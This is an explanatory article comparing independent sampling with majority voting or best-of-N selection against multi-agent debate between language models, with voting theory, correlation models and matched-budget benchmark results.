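# Independent sampling with voting or selection, compared with multi-agent exchange between language models

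## What it means to sample independently and then vote or select

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it often gives different answers to the same question. Developers use this variation in two ways. Independent sampling generates several complete answers to the same input, without showing any of them to another attempt, and then determines the result by voting or choosing among them. Coordinated exchange covers any scheme in which the input to one model call (a single request and its reply) includes what another attempt has written. Most systems that researchers call multi-agent use coordinated exchange. Several copies of a model, or several different models, act as "agents" that read each other's answers, criticise them or divide up the work.

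Exchange usually has higher latency (the time from the request to the final answer) because a call that reads another call's answer has to wait for it. It also uses more computation. So the case for exchange depends on whether reading other attempts improves the answer more than using the same resources for more independent attempts would. A comparison has a matched budget when both methods are allowed the same amount of a named resource, such as tokens, calls, money or time.

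### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and predicts again, as described in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, a small early difference ("Let x be the number of rubies" instead of "There were 140 rubies") can lead to a different line of reasoning in the rest of the reply.

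The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The software divides the raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have about 94% and 6% at 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at 2. At 0 the model always takes the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Even then, a commercial service may return different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation mainly to server load. The number of requests a server processes together changes the order in which it adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the result.

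Choosing a temperature for voting involves a trade-off. Lower values make the samples agree more often but restrict the variety of reasoning behind them, according to *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025). Near 0, a vote over many samples adds little to a single sample. Very high values make the output unusable. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), replies at temperature 2 strayed so far from the requested format that the researchers could not find the labels in them. Users of many recent models can still draw several samples, but only at the temperature the vendor has set. GPT-5 accepts only the default value of 1, according to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The programming site Real Python reports the same restriction for Anthropic's models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

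Samples are "independent" here in the sense that the model generates each one without seeing the others. Their mistakes can still be related, because all the samples come from one model and one wording of the question, and a misleading phrase can lead most of them to the same mistake. Error correlation is the degree to which samples fail on the same questions. When it is high, voting can correct few mistakes.

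### Drawing, extracting and combining

Independent sampling followed by a single vote or selection, with no further exchange, is called single-turn aggregation. A program sends the same prompt N times, extracts the final answer from each reply, and combines the N answers into one.

Answers must be extracted and put in a standard form, because otherwise "595", "595 gems" and "five hundred and ninety-five" would count as three different answers. The procedure in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) looks for a marker such as the word "Answer", takes the number that follows, strips the formatting, turns number words into numerals and standardises the spacing before counting the votes.

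The simplest way to combine samples is a majority vote, which returns the most frequent answer even if fewer than half of the samples gave it. Its best-known form is self-consistency, from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before the answer (chain of thought), sampled many such chains and voted on the final answers only. Their hypothesis was that correct lines of reasoning, however different, tend to agree on the final answer more often than mistaken ones do. With 40 samples, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Most of the gain came from the first few samples, and they advised starting with five or ten. They also found that accuracy tended to be higher when a larger share of samples agreed with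 the winning answer, so that share can serve as a rough measure of confidence.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, applied the same procedure beyond chain-of-thought prompts and tested how much performance improves as the number of samples grows. In their best-known result, Llama2-13B reached 59% on GSM8K with 40 samples, while the much larger Llama2-70B reached 54% with one. However, the smaller model's 40 runs took roughly seven times as much computation as the larger model's single run. With 40 samples of its own, the larger model reached 74%. Both papers used models that are now far behind the frontier, and they are included here because they established the baseline.

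A weighted vote lets some answers count for more than others. Whether this helps depends on what the weights measure. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues weighted each answer by the probability the model assigned to its text, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote. The model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong solutions, so the weights carried almost no information about which were right. *DarkForest* (2026) weighted each agent by its calibrated reliability. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of specialist knowledge, this raised accuracy from 53.00% to 56.38% on the same answers.

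Selection, or best-of-N, returns one of the N samples unchanged. It relies on a checker to choose the sample, which can be a test suite for a program, a proof checker, a scoring model trained to rate solutions, or a judge model that compares them. Voting succeeds only if the correct answer is the most frequent one, whereas selection needs it to appear just once, provided that the checker identifies it. The accuracy of selection therefore cannot exceed the coverage, which is the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. With a poor checker, accuracy stays far below coverage. When Xuezhi Wang and colleagues picked the sample to which the model assigned the highest probability, they gained much less than by voting on the same number of samples.

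Voting on exact matches needs short answers that a program can compare, such as a number, a letter or a yes. Selection also works on essays and computer programs if there is a checker for them. Li and colleagues adapted voting to free text with an algorithm that measures how similar each sample is to every other, adds up the scores and returns the sample with the highest total. For code, they measured similarity with BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on a standard programming test rose from 67% to 73%. However, BLEU compares wording rather than behaviour, so two correct programs written in different styles count as disagreeing.

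### One question through a vote

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) illustrate their method with a math problem about counting the gems in a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in total.

Suppose that five independent samples end in 595, 225, 560, 595 and 805. The answers 225 and 560 are mistakes from the published example, and 805 comes from adding 35 rubies instead of subtracting them. The vote returns 595, which wins with two votes out of five because the three wrong answers all differ. The procedure takes five calls, each of which receives only the question, and all five can run at once. An ordinary program counts the votes without any further call.

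If two samples had made the same mistake and arrived at 560, the vote would have tied. Over many samples, the result depends on the margin, which is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. More samples make the vote more likely to be right when the margin is positive and more likely to be wrong when it is negative.

### The same question through a debate

In a debate, agents answer, read each other's answers and revise, over one or more rounds. Du and colleagues first have each agent solve the problem alone, then show it the other agents' solutions and ask for an updated response. A prompt that presented the other solutions as additional advice led to longer debates and better final answers than one that asked the agent to base its update on them.

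In an example published by Du and colleagues, two agents count gems. The first sets up an equation wrongly and answers 225, while the second answers 595, which is correct. After reading the second solution, the first agent corrects the number of rubies to 140 but wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds and gets 560. After one more exchange, both agents answer 595. This takes six calls, two for the opening answers and four for the two rounds of revision. The exchange corrected the first agent's mistake, but the second agent had the right total from the start. Du and colleagues also report cases in which every agent starts out wrong and the debate ends on the right answer. Voting can't do that, because it can only return an answer that appears in at least one sample.

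With five agents, the two-round debate looks like this:

| Stage | Calls | What each call reads |
|---|---|---|
| Opening answers | 5 | The question |
| First round of exchange | 5 | The question and the opening answers |
| Second round of exchange | 5 | The question and the revised answers |
| Final vote | 0 | A program counts the last five answers |

Papers differ on whether the opening answers count as a round, so with five agents, "two rounds" can mean ten calls or fifteen. They also differ on which agents read each other's answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, distinguish decentralised debate, where every agent reads all the others' answers, from sparse debate, where each reads only a few neighbours' answers, and from centralised debate, where one agent gathers the answers and writes the update.

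Counting fifteen calls also understates the resources a debate uses, because later calls have longer inputs. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a formula for the number of independent samples that would use as many tokens as a debate. If the question is 100 tokens, each answer is 200, and each agent reads its four peers' latest answers, the fifteen-call debate uses as many tokens as about 42 independent samples. The equivalent number is lower in money, because vendors charge less for input than for output. At the prices in Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the debate costs as much as about 22 samples. Which of these numbers makes a fair comparison depends on the resource that matters to the user.

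### Other rivals

Mixture-of-agents replaces discussion with layers of model calls. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, had six models answer a prompt separately. In the next layer, six calls each read all six answers and wrote a new one, and in the last layer a single model merged the results. This takes thirteen calls in three successive steps. The merging prompt instructs the model to synthesize the answers critically, since some may be biased or wrong. The first-layer answers can also all come from one model at a temperature above 0, in which case that layer is independent sampling. Using different models helped in their tests. On a benchmark of open-ended instructions with GPT-4 as the judge, a two-layer system scored 61.3% with answers from six models and 56.7% with six answers from one model. According to *VeriMoA* (2025),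 the method's weak point is that a merging call can mishandle a good solution and lose it between layers.

An orchestrator divides a task among workers instead of having each one attempt all of it. The orchestrator is a model call that splits the task into parts and writes instructions for the worker calls, then combines their results or writes further instructions. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe a version, in beta since October 2026, in which an agent writes a program that runs many agents in phases and combines their results, for instance to review hundreds of documents. The workers have different inputs, so there is usually nothing to vote on. The corresponding baseline is several attempts at the whole task.

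The remaining alternative is for a single model to use the extra computation on one long chain of reasoning, in which it checks and revises its own earlier steps. On Claude Opus 5.5 this thinking is always on, and Anthropic's "effort" setting controls its depth. A long chain can build on what it has already worked out, which separate short attempts cannot do, but its steps have to run one after another. The two methods are easy to combine, since voting over five answers from such a model means voting over the results of five long chains.

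Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies these systems by what each call receives as input. If every call receives only the task and its own earlier output, and a fixed rule produces the final answer, the system involves no communication, however many calls it makes. By this criterion, votes and long chains do not involve communication, but debates, mixtures of agents and orchestrators do.

### Why one answer is the wrong opponent

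A debate among five agents begins with five independent answers. Taking the majority answer at that point is a five-sample vote, which is why Choi and colleagues treat majority voting as a debate with zero rounds. Comparing a finished debate with a single answer therefore combines the effect of four extra samples with the effect of the exchange, which may help or hurt. In the experiments of Choi and colleagues, as averaged by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate 71.5% and a vote on the opening answers 74.7%. The debate was more accurate than a single answer but less accurate than a vote taken before the exchange began.

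A smaller baseline is a problem only when the debate wins. If a five-sample vote equals or beats a fifteen-call debate, the exchange did not justify its extra calls, and there is no need to equalise the budgets. If the debate wins, the result is open until someone gives the vote as many tokens, or as much money, as the debate used. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi formalises this as a rule that a gain counts only against a baseline with at least equal resources.

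A system that draws N samples independently and then has one last model call read them all and produce the answer falls between independent sampling and multi-agent exchange. Each sample is generated without access to the others, as in single-turn aggregation, but the last call uses what the earlier calls wrote, as in an exchange. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes every such system as communicating, and as the smallest possible communicating system. If the last call is a judge that must return one of the samples unchanged, it performs selection, and coverage still limits it. If it writes a new answer, the system is a mixture-of-agents with a single merging step, and it can in principle be right even when every sample is wrong.

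Junlin Wang and colleagues gave the same model the same proposed answers and asked it either to pick one or to write a new one. The new answers scored clearly higher. On their benchmark, a GPT-4 judge chooses the reply it prefers, and a merged reply can combine good points from several drafts. In the treasure chest problem there is nothing to merge, because the only correct total is 595.

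## Theory: when a vote helps and what communication can add

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet studied a jury that chooses between two verdicts by majority. He assumed that every juror is right with the same probability p and that the jurors' mistakes are independent. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows. If p is below one half, the majority does worse than a single juror, and a large jury is almost always wrong.

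The same arithmetic applies to a model's samples on a question with two possible answers. With five samples at p = 0.6, the vote is right if three, four or five samples are right. The probabilities of these cases are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.683. At p = 0.4, the sum is 0.317.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves the general result by adding samples two at a time. A new pair can change the outcome only if the earlier majority led by one vote and both new samples go against it. The pair is more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one exactly when p exceeds one half. The gains also shrink quickly. At p = 0.6, the first extra pair adds 4.8 percentage points, the second 3.5 and the third 2.8.

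Here p applies to a single question. A model that scores 60% on a test may be much more likely to answer some questions correctly than others, and this variation changes the effect of voting, as the last column of this table shows.

| Samples | p = 0.6 on every question | p = 0.4 on every question | p = 0.8 on half the questions, 0.4 on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 62.4% |
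| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 63.0% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 29.0% | 62.8% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 57.7% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 51% |

On the mixed test, voting with five samples raises accuracy by three points. Adding more samples then lowers it, because the vote already gets nearly all the easy questions right and keeps getting worse on the hard ones. With enough samples, voting becomes less accurate than a single answer. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) cites earlier work that derives the same kind of rise and fall from differences in difficulty between questions.

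### More than two possible answers

On most questions wrong samples can disagree with each other, and then the right answer can win with much less than half of the votes. It only needs a positive margin over the most likely wrong answer. Choi and colleagues prove this for K possible answers and a margin Δ. If the number of samples N is larger than K/Δ², the vote is right with probability at least

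1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

The proof compares each answer's share of the vote with its true probability. If these differences add up to less than Δ across all answers, the right answer wins the vote. The probability of a larger total difference shrinks exponentially as N grows.

If a question has four options, and a sample gives the right one with probability 0.4 and each wrong one with probability 0.2, a sample is wrong more often than right, but the right option leads each wrong one by a margin of 0.2. Voting over five samples, with ties broken at random, already raises accuracy from 0.40 to 0.51. The theorem gives no guarantee until there are more than 100 samples, and its lower bound on accuracy is 0.63 at 400 samples and 0.98 at 900. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a bound, 1 − (K − 1)exp(−NΔ²/2), that is much tighter here and reaches 0.999 at 400. It follows from considering each wrong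 answer separately, since each sample changes the right answer's lead over that answer by at most one vote. Neither bound is useful for five samples, but both show that accuracy approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, however small the positive margin.

The margin depends on how many samples are wrong and on how they are distributed across the wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues define error concentration, c, as the share of wrong samples that give the most common wrong answer. The margin is then p − c(1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If all wrong samples agree, c is 1 and the threshold is one half, as in Condorcet's theorem. If they are spread evenly over three wrong answers, c is one third and the threshold drops to one quarter.

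Voting can help or hurt on the treasure chest problem, depending on how the wrong samples are distributed. If the errors are scattered slips in arithmetic, the right answer may win the vote comfortably even when only 40% of samples reach it. But if four out of five wrong samples add the 35 rubies instead of subtracting them, 805 has a probability of 0.48 against 0.40 for the right answer, and every further sample makes 805 more likely to win. Five such samples still include the right total at least once in 92% of cases, so a checker could select it even when 805 wins the vote.

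### Samples that fail together

Once the prompt is fixed, samples from a single model are independent draws. But their errors are correlated across questions, because some questions are harder for the model than others. In the mixed test above, if one sample is wrong, the question is probably hard, so the next sample is more likely to be wrong too. The correlation between errors in that test is 0.17.

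A standard formula expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. Give each sample a score, and suppose that every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ. The average of n such scores varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, five samples count as 2.3 and a hundred count as 3.26. As n grows the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of samples is worth more than about 3.3 independent ones.

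Nguyen and colleagues combine the margin and the effective votes in one estimate of group accuracy. They score a sample +1 if it is right, −1 if it gives the strongest wrong answer and 0 otherwise, so the expected score equals the margin. The vote is correct when the group's average score is above zero. If that average roughly follows a bell curve, the accuracy depends on the margin times the square root of the effective votes, divided by the standard deviation of one score. For two answers and p = 0.6, this gives 0.68 for five independent samples, close to the exact 0.683. At ρ = 0.3, it gives 0.62 for five samples and at most 0.65 for any number.

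The estimate can be misleading because it treats a test average as the probability on each question, a simplification that Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. For the mixed test, it predicts that accuracy will rise towards 0.69, but the true limit is 0.50. The effective number of votes is useful for judging how soon extra samples stop adding much, but it doesn't reliably predict final accuracy when questions vary in difficulty.

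When the margin is negative, a group with less correlated errors settles on the wrong answer more reliably.

### A debate in which every answer has the same pull

Choi and colleagues model what changes when agents can read each other's answers. They represent an agent's belief as a list of positive weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. The weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities. In each round, the agent counts the answers it reads, including its own previous one, and adds the counts to the weights.

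Suppose five identical agents start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the only wrong one, so each agent's belief in the right answer is 0.6. Every agent reads all five answers and adds 1 to the matching weight for each. If four answers are right, the weights become 7 and 3, and the belief rises to 0.7. If only two are right, the weights become 5 and 5, and it falls to 0.5. The average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.6. Choi and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer is a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. A particular debate may raise or lower that belief, but the exchange doesn't change it on average.

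The proof by Choi and colleagues requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds when identical agents all read each other, but it can fail in a ring, where each agent reads only itself and two neighbours. In their example, four agents in a ring have beliefs of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 after one round. The third agent then reads neighbours who are better informed, and its expected belief rises to 0.25. But the expected beliefs of the two agents beside it drop to 0.375, so the average of all four stays at 0.35.

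The result depends on the counting rule, under which right and wrong answers each add one to the count. Agents in the model cannot notice that one argument is sound and another contains a mistake. Belief in the correct answer would rise on average if right answers had even slightly more influence than wrong ones, and fall if confident mistakes had more. The theorem is best read as a baseline for agents that only count answers, and experiments are needed to show whether real language models do only that.

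Even within the model, the vote can become less accurate while the average belief stays steady. After one round, all five agents have updated on the same counts, so they lean the same way and their errors are more correlated. In the example with weights 3 and 2, each agent is still right with probability 0.6, but the probability that their vote is right falls from 0.683 before the exchange to 0.667 after it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a more extreme version for agents that copy each other at a constant rate. The effective number of votes falls towards one, and the accuracy of the vote falls towards that of a single sample.

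Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds, before any vote. They describe the curves as essentially flat, and several are. Qwen2.5-7B started and ended at 80.2% on medical questions, and went from 79.0% to 78.7% on a sentence-completion test. But its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic and from 77.4% to 72.9% on grade-school mathematics. Llama3.1-8B's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 63.4% after the first round to 69.8% after the second.

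They also tested neutrality more directly on formal logic. They stopped a debate after a given round, ran the next round five times from the same point and compared the average accuracy with the accuracy before it. The two differed by at most 2.3 points for either model. But the test covered only 126 questions and small models, and small differences can add up over several rounds. Neutrality seems to be a fair first approximation for these models on some tasks but wrong on others.

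### When a round of exchange helps and when it hurts

The drift on formal logic calls for a model in which a round can have a direction. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses two numbers. Let a be the chance that a round corrects an agent that was wrong, and b the chance that it spoils the answer of an agent that was right. If p is the accuracy before the round, the accuracy after it is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

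The gain from corrections, (1 − p)a, equals the loss from spoiled answers, pb, at the threshold

p* = a / (a + b).

A round raises accuracy below p*, where there are many wrong answers to correct, and lowers it above p*, where there are more right answers to lose. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the exchange is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and the threshold is 0.67. An agent that starts at 0.8 still falls to 0.76 after one round, while one that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.55. Each further round closes 30% of the remaining gap to 0.67.

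This may be why the same form of debate helps a weak model and harms a strong one. It also fits the formal logic results of Choi and colleagues better than constant accuracy would. Accuracy fell by 4.5 points in the first step and by about one point in each of the last two, as if it were settling at a threshold near 0.40.

The model assumes that a and b stay the same whatever the peers have written. That is surely false in a real debate, since an agent is more likely to change its answer when four peers all agree on a different one than when a single peer disagrees. Both rates are easy to count in a transcript, but resampling alone can produce many corrected answers. An agent that ignores its peers and answers again with accuracy 0.6 each time will correct 60% of its wrong answers and spoil 40% of its right ones, which gives a threshold of 0.6. For this reason, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asks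 for a control run without communication before such changes are attributed to persuasion.

Debate can also raise each agent's accuracy and still not beat a vote. Suppose five agents each start with an accuracy of 0.6 and always agree by the end of the debate. Their final vote is then no more accurate than any one of them, so the debate has to raise each agent's accuracy to 0.683 to match a vote on their initial answers. The required accuracy is higher if the vote can use as many tokens as the debate. For a three-round debate among five agents on MMLU-Pro, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that each agent's standardised margin would have to be 2.1 to 3.7 times that of a single sample.

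### Agents with the same input

Another argument tries to settle the matter without modeling how agents change their minds. It uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing data cannot increase what the data reveal about something else. For example, a photocopy of a letter may lose words, but it cannot reveal more about the sender than the letter does.

Tran and Kiela (2026) apply this to agents in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents pass on after reading C. Since M comes from C, it contains at most as much information about Y as C does. They conclude that the best possible guess from C is wrong no more often than the best possible guess from M, because an agent that has C could produce the same messages itself and apply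 the same method. It may also do better, because the messages may have left something out.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a closely related proposition about the whole transcript of a debate. Each agent may hold private evidence in addition to the shared prompt. Suppose this evidence adds no information about the answer beyond what the prompt already provides, as when every agent receives the same prompt. Each message then depends only on the prompt, the uninformative evidence and random draws unrelated to the answer. The best possible reader of the prompt and transcript together is therefore no more accurate than the best possible reader of the prompt alone, however long the agents talk.

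Both proofs are sound, but they concern the best possible reader, a standard real models don't meet. In the treasure chest problem, the prompt fully determines the answer, so the ideal reader gets 595 at once and doesn't need a debate, a chain of reasoning or a vote. Forty samples depend only on the prompt and random draws, so they contain no more information about the answer than the prompt does. Yet Xuezhi Wang and colleagues found that voting over them raised PaLM's accuracy by almost 18 points. Real models are limited by how much they can work out, so extra computation helps them even when it adds no new facts.

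The argument applies equally to debate and voting, so it cannot rank debate below voting. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi says explicitly that the proposition implies no ordering of debate and self-consistency at equal tokens. Only measurement can show whether communication or independent sampling improves results more for the same computation. The argument does show that if copies of one model with the same prompt do better after a debate, the reason is not that they pooled their evidence.

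Tran and Kiela add an exception, which arises because models do not use long inputs perfectly. For example, they overlook facts in the middle of a document or follow irrelevant passages. A single agent then works from a degraded version of C, and the inequality no longer guarantees that this version is at least as informative as the messages, which other agents may have extracted from the full text. Five agents that each summarise one chapter could in principle preserve more of a book than one agent that loses track of details while reading all of it. Tran and Kiela predict that the single agent will perform better when it can use its context well, and that its advantage will shrink as the context becomes harder to use. Messages also take up room that the agent reading them could have used for reasoning.

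Discussion can change a group's answers without adding evidence. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested panels of three agents, all built on one model, on judging whether a text supports a claim. Compared with a single judge, the panel was 8.5 points more accurate on one benchmark and 4.4 points less accurate on another. Across all six benchmarks, there were two reliable gains, one reliable loss and three inconclusive differences. The second-round arguments contained little that was new. Much of the change came from the panel favoring one verdict more, which helps on tests where that verdict is often right and hurts elsewhere. The single judge used a different variant of the model, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of debate, but the shift within the panel is what we would expect if the agents had nothing new to tell each other.

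### A theorem that favours debate

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion from Choi and colleagues. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, they prove that, under certain conditions, a debate is more likely to reach the right answer than a majority vote on the opening answers.

In this model, every answer comes from a "concept", an underlying way of understanding the task, and one concept is true. Each agent has a degree of belief in each concept and updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule when it reads the other agents' responses. It multiplies its prior belief in a concept by the probability of the task under that concept and by the probability of each response under it. A response that is likely under the true concept and unlikely under the others shifts the agent towards the truth.

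The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The true concept leads to right answers more often than any other concept does.
- The task itself is more probable under the true concept than under any other.
- No agent rules out any concept from the start.
- Given the concept, an agent's response does not depend on anything it has read, and the agents' responses are independent of each other.
- At least one opening response fits the true concept better than it fits any other. Hu and colleagues call this the initial seed of correct reasoning.

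Hu and colleagues concede that the first assumption may weaken when a task is ambiguous, and that independence may fail if agents copy or refer to each other. The second concession is a large one because agents in a debate do refer to each other. Hu and colleagues consider independence a reasonable assumption when agents write in parallel. But if those agents have all read the same transcript, a mistake in it can mislead all of them.

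The seed supports a first theorem, that agents who read a set of responses with at least one seed will on average be more accurate than agents who read a set with none. The theorem does not compare the agents with their own earlier answers or with a vote. Suppose there are two concepts and an agent's prior belief is evenly divided between them. The task favours the true concept by 1.5 to 1, a right response favours it by 4 to 1, and a wrong response favours the false concept by 4 to 1. If one response is right and four are wrong, the odds on the true concept are 1.5 × 4 ÷ 256, so the agent gives it a probability of 2.3%. With five wrong responses, the probability would be 0.15%. The seed raises the probability about fifteenfold, which is consistent with the theorem, but the agent is still almost certain of the false concept.

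The one right response might instead favour the true concept by 10 to 1, because its reasoning is hard to explain any other way, while each of the four wrong ones favours the false concept by only 1.2 to 1. The agent's belief in the true concept then rises to 88%, and the debate will probably overturn the four-to-one majority, which a vote could never do. This is the strongest case for communication on a shared question, and it depends on right reasoning being easier to recognise than wrong reasoning. That may well be true of a proof that others can check line by line, but probably not of a recalled date.

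When the opening majority is right, the vote is right, and the exchange can only preserve that result or lose it. To beat the vote on average, a debate must therefore correct wrong majorities more often than it overturns right ones, and having a seed does not ensure this.

The experiments of Hu and colleagues fit this mixed reading better than they fit a general advantage. They compared a seven-sample vote with debates of up to ten rounds among seven agents. In most of the tests, the models judged other models' answers. Debate scored higher in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, lower in six and the same in one. Its largest gain was 4.1 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on judging how well replies follow instructions. Its largest loss was 7.8 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of reasoning questions. Gemini, the strongest of the models, gained on all six benchmarks, which would make sense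 if stronger models are better at recognising a good argument. But many of the differences are within the reported margins of error, and the debates used far more calls than the vote.

Hu and colleagues also counted how many of the seven agents were right after each round on one of the judging benchmarks. The counts were widely spread at first, but by the second round they had clustered at seven and zero. An average over the agents would not show this change. The counting model predicts this growing correlation, and it appears even in a paper that argues for debate.

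Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theorems are compatible. They call debate "neutral" when identical agents exchange answers symmetrically and "corrective" when one response is distinctly more informative than the rest. They therefore propose that a leading agent should answer alone and consult others only when it is uncertain. In their data, the model's token probabilities were a useful guide to its uncertainty. Answers whose lowest token probability was at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for answers where it was below 0.5.

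They also derive a minimum gain from consulting selectively. It is the share of questions on which the leader is uncertain, times the chance that a consulted peer has a correct seed, times the improvement when the leader reads one. If the leader is uncertain on 30% of questions, half of the consultations supply a correct seed, and reading one adds 20 points, the overall gain is at least three points over the leader's own answers. But the derivation assumes that reading a right answer helps and that reading only wrong ones does no harm on average. The two earlier theorems differ on this same asymmetry. The reconciliation correctly identifies the disputed quantity, but experiments have to measure its size.

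### Three routes to a gain

According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication can raise accuracy when the agents hold different information, when something outside the group checks their changes, or when their errors are less correlated.

Communication helps most clearly when each agent has only part of the information needed. Suppose three agents each see a different fair coin flip and are asked whether the number of heads is odd. One or two of the flips reveal nothing about the answer, but all three determine it. A vote among the agents is right half the time, however many samples they draw, because more sampling doesn't tell an agent what the other coins show. Agents who report their coins to each other can always be right.

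Agents need different information for a gain of this kind, but they must also mention what they know and use what they hear. If a decision needs six private facts and each independently comes up with probability 0.7, all six come up in only 12% of discussions. Hidden-profile tests are built on this problem and measure how often models fail at it.

An outside check, such as a test suite or a proof checker, changes the two rates behind the threshold because it can accept corrected answers and reject spoiled ones. In the earlier example, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, an agent at 0.8 lost four points in a round. If a checker lets through 90% of the corrections and 10% of the harmful changes, the rates become 0.18 and 0.01, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.95, and the same agent gains accuracy. Even a much weaker checker would help this agent. If 90% of the corrections still get through, a round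 raises accuracy as long as fewer than 45% of the harmful changes do.

Choi and colleagues tested the limiting case of a perfect check by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. In five-round debates on formal logic with Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 50.0% to 68.3%, compared with 54.0% for a plain vote. Such a check requires the answer key, so it isn't available in practice. They also tried a realistic substitute, in which agents kept an answer if it matched the previous round's majority, or switched to the majority answer 30% of the time. With two rounds of exchange, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was about 76%, up from 73% for ordinary debate, which recovered most of the accuracy lost to debate but did not improve on the plain vote's 77%.

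A fair comparison gives a real checker to both methods, since independent sampling can also use one by selecting a sample that passes. The case for communication then depends on whether agents that read a failed attempt, or the checker's error message, write better answers than agents that start afresh.

The third condition is less correlated errors, and the effective-votes formula shows how much this could help. If using different models instead of copies of one model reduced ρ from 0.3 to 0.1, five votes would count as 3.6 instead of 2.3, and the ceiling would rise from 3.3 to 10. A vote over single answers from five different models captures this gain without any communication. Exchange tends to reduce the gain, because agents that read each other's answers come to make the same mistakes. Communication between different models has its own advantage only when one model can recognise and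 correct an error that another cannot.

Lower correlation doesn't always improve a vote either. In an exploratory test on 250 questions, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B. The correlation fell by 0.175, but the vote's accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. This is consistent with the formula, since accuracy depends on the margin as well as the number of effective votes, and an added model that makes different mistakes may also make more of them.

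## Experiments that give voting and debate the same budget

Theory does not establish how often real agents adopt a right answer from a peer or abandon a right answer of their own. Researchers have measured the result of these changes mostly on questions with short answers that a program can check against a key. Their findings differ, partly because "the same budget" can mean the same number of agents, answers, tokens or seconds.

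### Five votes or five debaters

Choi and colleagues held only the number of agents equal. Five copies of a model answered the questions of seven benchmarks, and the researchers either counted the votes at once or let the agents debate first. They also tried longer debates, as well as sparse and centralised ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best of these was a two-round debate in which every agent reads all the others:

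| Test | One answer | Five-sample vote | Debate, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| Judging which reply people prefer (HH-RLHF) | 47.7% | 48.7% | 49.7% |
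| Average | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |

The vote's entire lead comes from the two mathematics tests. On arithmetic, a vote on the opening answers was right 99% of the time, but a vote after two rounds of discussion was right only 76% of the time, less often than a single answer. On the other five tests, the debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. On formal logic, the debate led by two questions out of 126.

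Because the debate used three times as many calls as the vote, its leads don't show that discussion helped.

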